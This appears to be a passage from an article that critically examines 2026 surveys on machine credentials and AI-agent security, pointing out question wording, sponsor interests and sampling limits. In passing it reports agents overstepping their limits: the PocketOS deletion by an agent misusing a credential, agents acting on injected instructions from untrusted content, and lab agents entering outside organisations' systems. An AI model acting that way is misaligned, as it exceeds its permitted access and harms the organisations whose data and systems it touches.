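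| Share of machine credentials rotated every 90 days | Organisations |
|---|---|
| More than 75% | 8% |
| Between half and 75% | About 18% |
| Fewer than half | 59% |
| Don't know | 15% |

The 92% therefore covers everyone outside the top group, including organisations that rotate most of their credentials and respondents who couldn't answer. SANS's own summary, *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), says that 92% don't rotate "the majority", which is wrong if about 18% rotate between half and three-quarters. The results are still bad, because at least 59% leave most of these credentials unchanged for more than three months.

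*The State of Identity Security* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, found that 34% of organisations regularly rotate or audit the accounts and keys that programs use, and 11% do so continually. The questions differ, but both surveys found that few companies do this thoroughly.

The SANS survey is less useful on agents. It found that 73% of organisations use "agentic AI or automations" that require credentials (Infosecurity Magazine gives 74%). That could include a company with no AI at all, since a script that copies a database every night is an automation that requires a credential. Press coverage has added errors. Infosecurity Magazine's headline attributes a 76% increase in machine identities to agents, but 76% is the share of organisations that reported any growth. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 5% of security leaders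 don't know whether their organisations have agents, although the figure covers only organisations already using them.

Rotation is also a poor measure of how safely a company manages its agents' credentials, because a company that gives each agent a login lasting twenty minutes has no agent password to rotate.

### The Semperis questions

Semperis sells software that protects and restores identity systems, the directories that record who may log in to what. It had the research firm Censuswide survey 1,100 organisations in eight countries in early 2026. Semperis' *The State of Identity Security in the AI Era* reports that 92% of them have AI on at least some local machines with access to SSH and encryption keys.

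The question was what percentage of the workforce has AI installed on local machines, "where it can access SSH and encryption keys". This wording assumes the access, so a manager who knows that a fifth of the staff have some AI program on their laptops would probably answer 20% without checking whether the program can read a key. Semperis then counted every answer above zero towards the 92%. The assumption is often right for coding agents, since even Claude Code's sandbox leaves private SSH keys readable by default, but "AI" also covers chat programs that never open a file.

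Semperis also found that 32% of companies are very confident they could fully regain control of their identity systems if an agent exposed an administrator's credentials to an attacker. That figure excludes companies that are only fairly confident, so the other 68% don't all expect to fail. A careful engineer might well not feel "very" confident about such a recovery. Semperis's product chief thinks many companies are too optimistic about recovery, so a higher figure might have reflected more overconfidence rather than better preparation.

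The study's most quoted figure is that 93% of organisations use agents for help desk tasks such as resetting passwords, or plan to within a year. Only 29% already do and the other 64% plan to, but Infosecurity Magazine headlined its report *Most Organizations Now Use AI Agents for Sensitive Security Tasks*.

### Reported incidents

In the 1Password survey, 33% of developers who use AI agents said their company had had a security incident or breach from overprivileged non-human identities. Among all 1,000 respondents, the figure was 27%. Non-human identities are accounts and keys that belong to programs instead of people. Most kinds existed long before agents, so neither figure is a rate of breaches by agents.

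The 33% comes from a survey in which 1Password gave people a list of credential problems and asked which of them their company had experienced with non-human identities. 1Password examined no logs, although Help Net Security introduces the figure, in an article about agents, with the words "The damage shows up in incident logs". A backup script that leaked an administrator's key would count. The question also had no time limit, so the incident could have happened before the company had any agents.

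The difference between 33% and 27% doesn't show whether agents cause incidents either. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of the 500 developers use agents. Then 132 of them reported an incident, as did 138 of the other 600 respondents, or 23%. That ten-point gap is probably too large to be chance, but it has several possible explanations. Companies that adopt agents early probably have more automation of every kind, and so more machine accounts that can go wrong. Developers who use agents may also pay more attention to credentials and hear about more incidents. Agents may have caused some of the incidents, but the survey can't show how many. Comparing agent users with developers at similar companies that don't use agents would be more useful, as would asking what caused each incident.

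Two other questions in the survey concern agents directly. Among developers, 47% agreed that one of their agents had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content. Some of these cases are surely prompt injection, as Atwell treats them, but the description also fits an agent that followed outdated installation steps on a web page without being attacked. On the other question, 19% of developers who use agents reported data leaks or privacy issues as a result. This is the survey's closest measure of how often agents cause harm, but we can't tell from it whether a credential was involved or how serious the leaks were.

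The most common credential problem in the survey was service disruptions or delays from causes such as expired or revoked credentials, which affected 38% of respondents' companies. One network administrator described a major outage that began when an agent's credential expired without anyone noticing.

In an earlier 1Password survey from 2025, 50% of 200 North American security leaders said their organisation had experienced a "confirmed or suspected" incident caused by AI or AI agents in the previous six months, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey* (2025). The figure is hard to use because it includes suspected incidents, and "caused by AI" could cover a phishing email that a criminal wrote with a chatbot. The fall from 50% to 27% between the two surveys is not evidence of improvement, because 1Password asked different questions of different people.

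### Measured incidents

There appears to be no independent count of breaches that began with an AI agent or its credentials. The closest is Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition found credential abuse in 39% of breaches, more than any other action it tracks, as 1Password notes in a post about securing agents. That figure includes passwords stolen from people and doesn't count agents separately. But the report warns that service and machine accounts will need more scrutiny as companies use agents more.

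Counting is difficult partly because an agent that uses a developer's login appears in the logs as the developer. More than two-thirds of organisations can't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, according to a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. If the finding is even roughly right, most companies couldn't give an accurate count.

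Sophos (2026) says that attackers' use of AI leaves no trace in the records of many incidents, so AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can prove. That inference is reasonable, but a vendor could also use the same lack of evidence to claim almost any number of attacks.

A useful count of incidents involving AI would need to define which incidents qualify. A survey could include the PocketOS deletion, the Salesloft Drift theft and the LiteLLM attack, though only the PocketOS deletion involved an agent misusing a credential. The count would also need a denominator, such as the number of companies running agents, or the total would rise with adoption even if each agent became safer. The number of agents is growing fast enough for this to matter. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface*, cites research by BeyondTrust, another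 security vendor, that found a 467% increase in active agents at companies within a year.

### Sponsors and samples

Most of these surveys come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they describe.

| Survey | Sponsor's interest | Who answered | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | Launched a product for monitoring agents in the same press release | 1,540 security professionals, 14 countries | October–November 2025 |
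| Cloud Security Alliance | Aembit sells identity management for agents | 228 IT and security professionals | January 2026 |
| Semperis | Sells recovery of identity systems | 1,100 organisations, eight countries | Early 2026 |
| SANS Institute | Had sponsors, but they had no role in design or analysis | More than 500 security professionals, mostly American | Published March 2026 |
| Atwell, for 1Password | Is building a credential broker | 1,000 employees at larger American firms | May–June 2026 |

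A company's commercial interest affects which questions it asks and which result it puts in the headline, though it doesn't mean that anyone invented the answers. Semperis, for example, sells recovery products and asked whether people were very confident of recovering. 1Password and Semperis deserve credit for publishing their question wording, without which readers couldn't find the weaknesses described here. The SANS survey is the most independent of the five, but vendors simplify its results when they repeat them. AuthMind, which sells identity security, distributes the report with the claim that 92% "fail to rotate".

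Sample size is a smaller problem than it looks. With a random sample of 1,000 people, chance alone would move a percentage by about three points in either direction, and with 200 people by about seven. But none of these samples is known to be random, and differences in wording and recruitment can matter far more. Three surveys asked how many organisations had suffered an identity-related breach in the past year:

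- SANS found 55%, counting attacks that led to unauthorised access.
- Sophos found 71% among 5,000 IT and security leaders, according to Security Management (2026).
- Palo Alto Networks found 90% among 2,930 decision-makers in 20 countries, according to iTnews' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026).

The samples are too large for chance to explain a range of 35 points. The mix of industries may explain some of it. Sophos found fewer breaches in IT, technology and telecoms (63%) than in energy and utilities (80%), and cybersecurity and technology firms were prominent in the SANS sample. Survey results differ this much even on the familiar question of whether a company had a breach, so figures for incidents involving agents deserve even less confidence.

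It can also be unclear whether a survey figure counts people or organisations. 1Password surveyed employees, not companies, so two colleagues could report the same breach, and a large employer could be counted many times. Yet Atwell writes that agents reach unapproved data "at 41% of organizations". Semperis describes its respondents as 1,100 organisations in one place and 1,100 professionals in another.

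### Why the concern is still informative

Sponsors' bias is a good reason to distrust the headlines, but not to dismiss every answer. A quarter of developers say they write credentials into code, which their employers would probably forbid. People usually understate such habits, so the true share may be higher. These answers also concern the respondents' own work, which people know better than their company's breaches or the year's most likely attacks.

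The worry has a sound technical basis too. Survey respondents are often the people who grant the permissions, and an agent that inherits a developer's credentials can do whatever those credentials allow, as the incidents at Amazon and PocketOS showed. Because statistics on a new kind of failure arrive late, it would be a mistake for a security team to wait for a reliable count of agent breaches before removing old keys from laptops, especially as removing them also protects against ordinary thieves.

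Concern also affects what companies do. Among 1Password's respondents who don't use agents at work, 44% gave security or privacy as a reason, making it the most common one. When 1Password asked what would let people expand their use of agents with confidence, 47% of respondents chose credentials that expire after each task, and 51% chose a complete audit trail. 1Password sells products of this kind and wrote the list of choices, so the exact ranking means little. Still, about half of these employees want the controls that a vault or broker can provide.

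The survey answers don't show how often AI agents cause breaches, so they are not evidence that agents cause a third of breaches or that agents have overtaken stolen passwords as a way into companies.

### Surveys before and after the summer of 2026

All five surveys in the table took place before July 2026. Between July and September, AI laboratories disclosed that their own agents had entered outside organisations' systems. The surveys therefore cannot show how these disclosures affected companies' views, and concern may well be higher now. 1Password published its results on 28 July, after the first disclosures, but its respondents had finished answering by 3 June. The Dark Reading poll is even older.

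There is little later evidence. Dashlane's *Misplaced Trust*, from late 2026, covers 800 IT and security leaders and 3,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and France. Dashlane, a competitor of 1Password, requires readers to fill in a registration form to get the results, and its public summary doesn't say when the survey was conducted. Even with dates, the survey would be hard to compare with the earlier ones because the respondents and questions differ.

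Darktrace is better placed to measure a change because it repeats its survey every year. If it asks the same question about agents again and publishes the results for each answer separately, readers can compare the share who are extremely or very concerned with the 45% of autumn 2025. The 92% would be a poor baseline because it could hardly rise.
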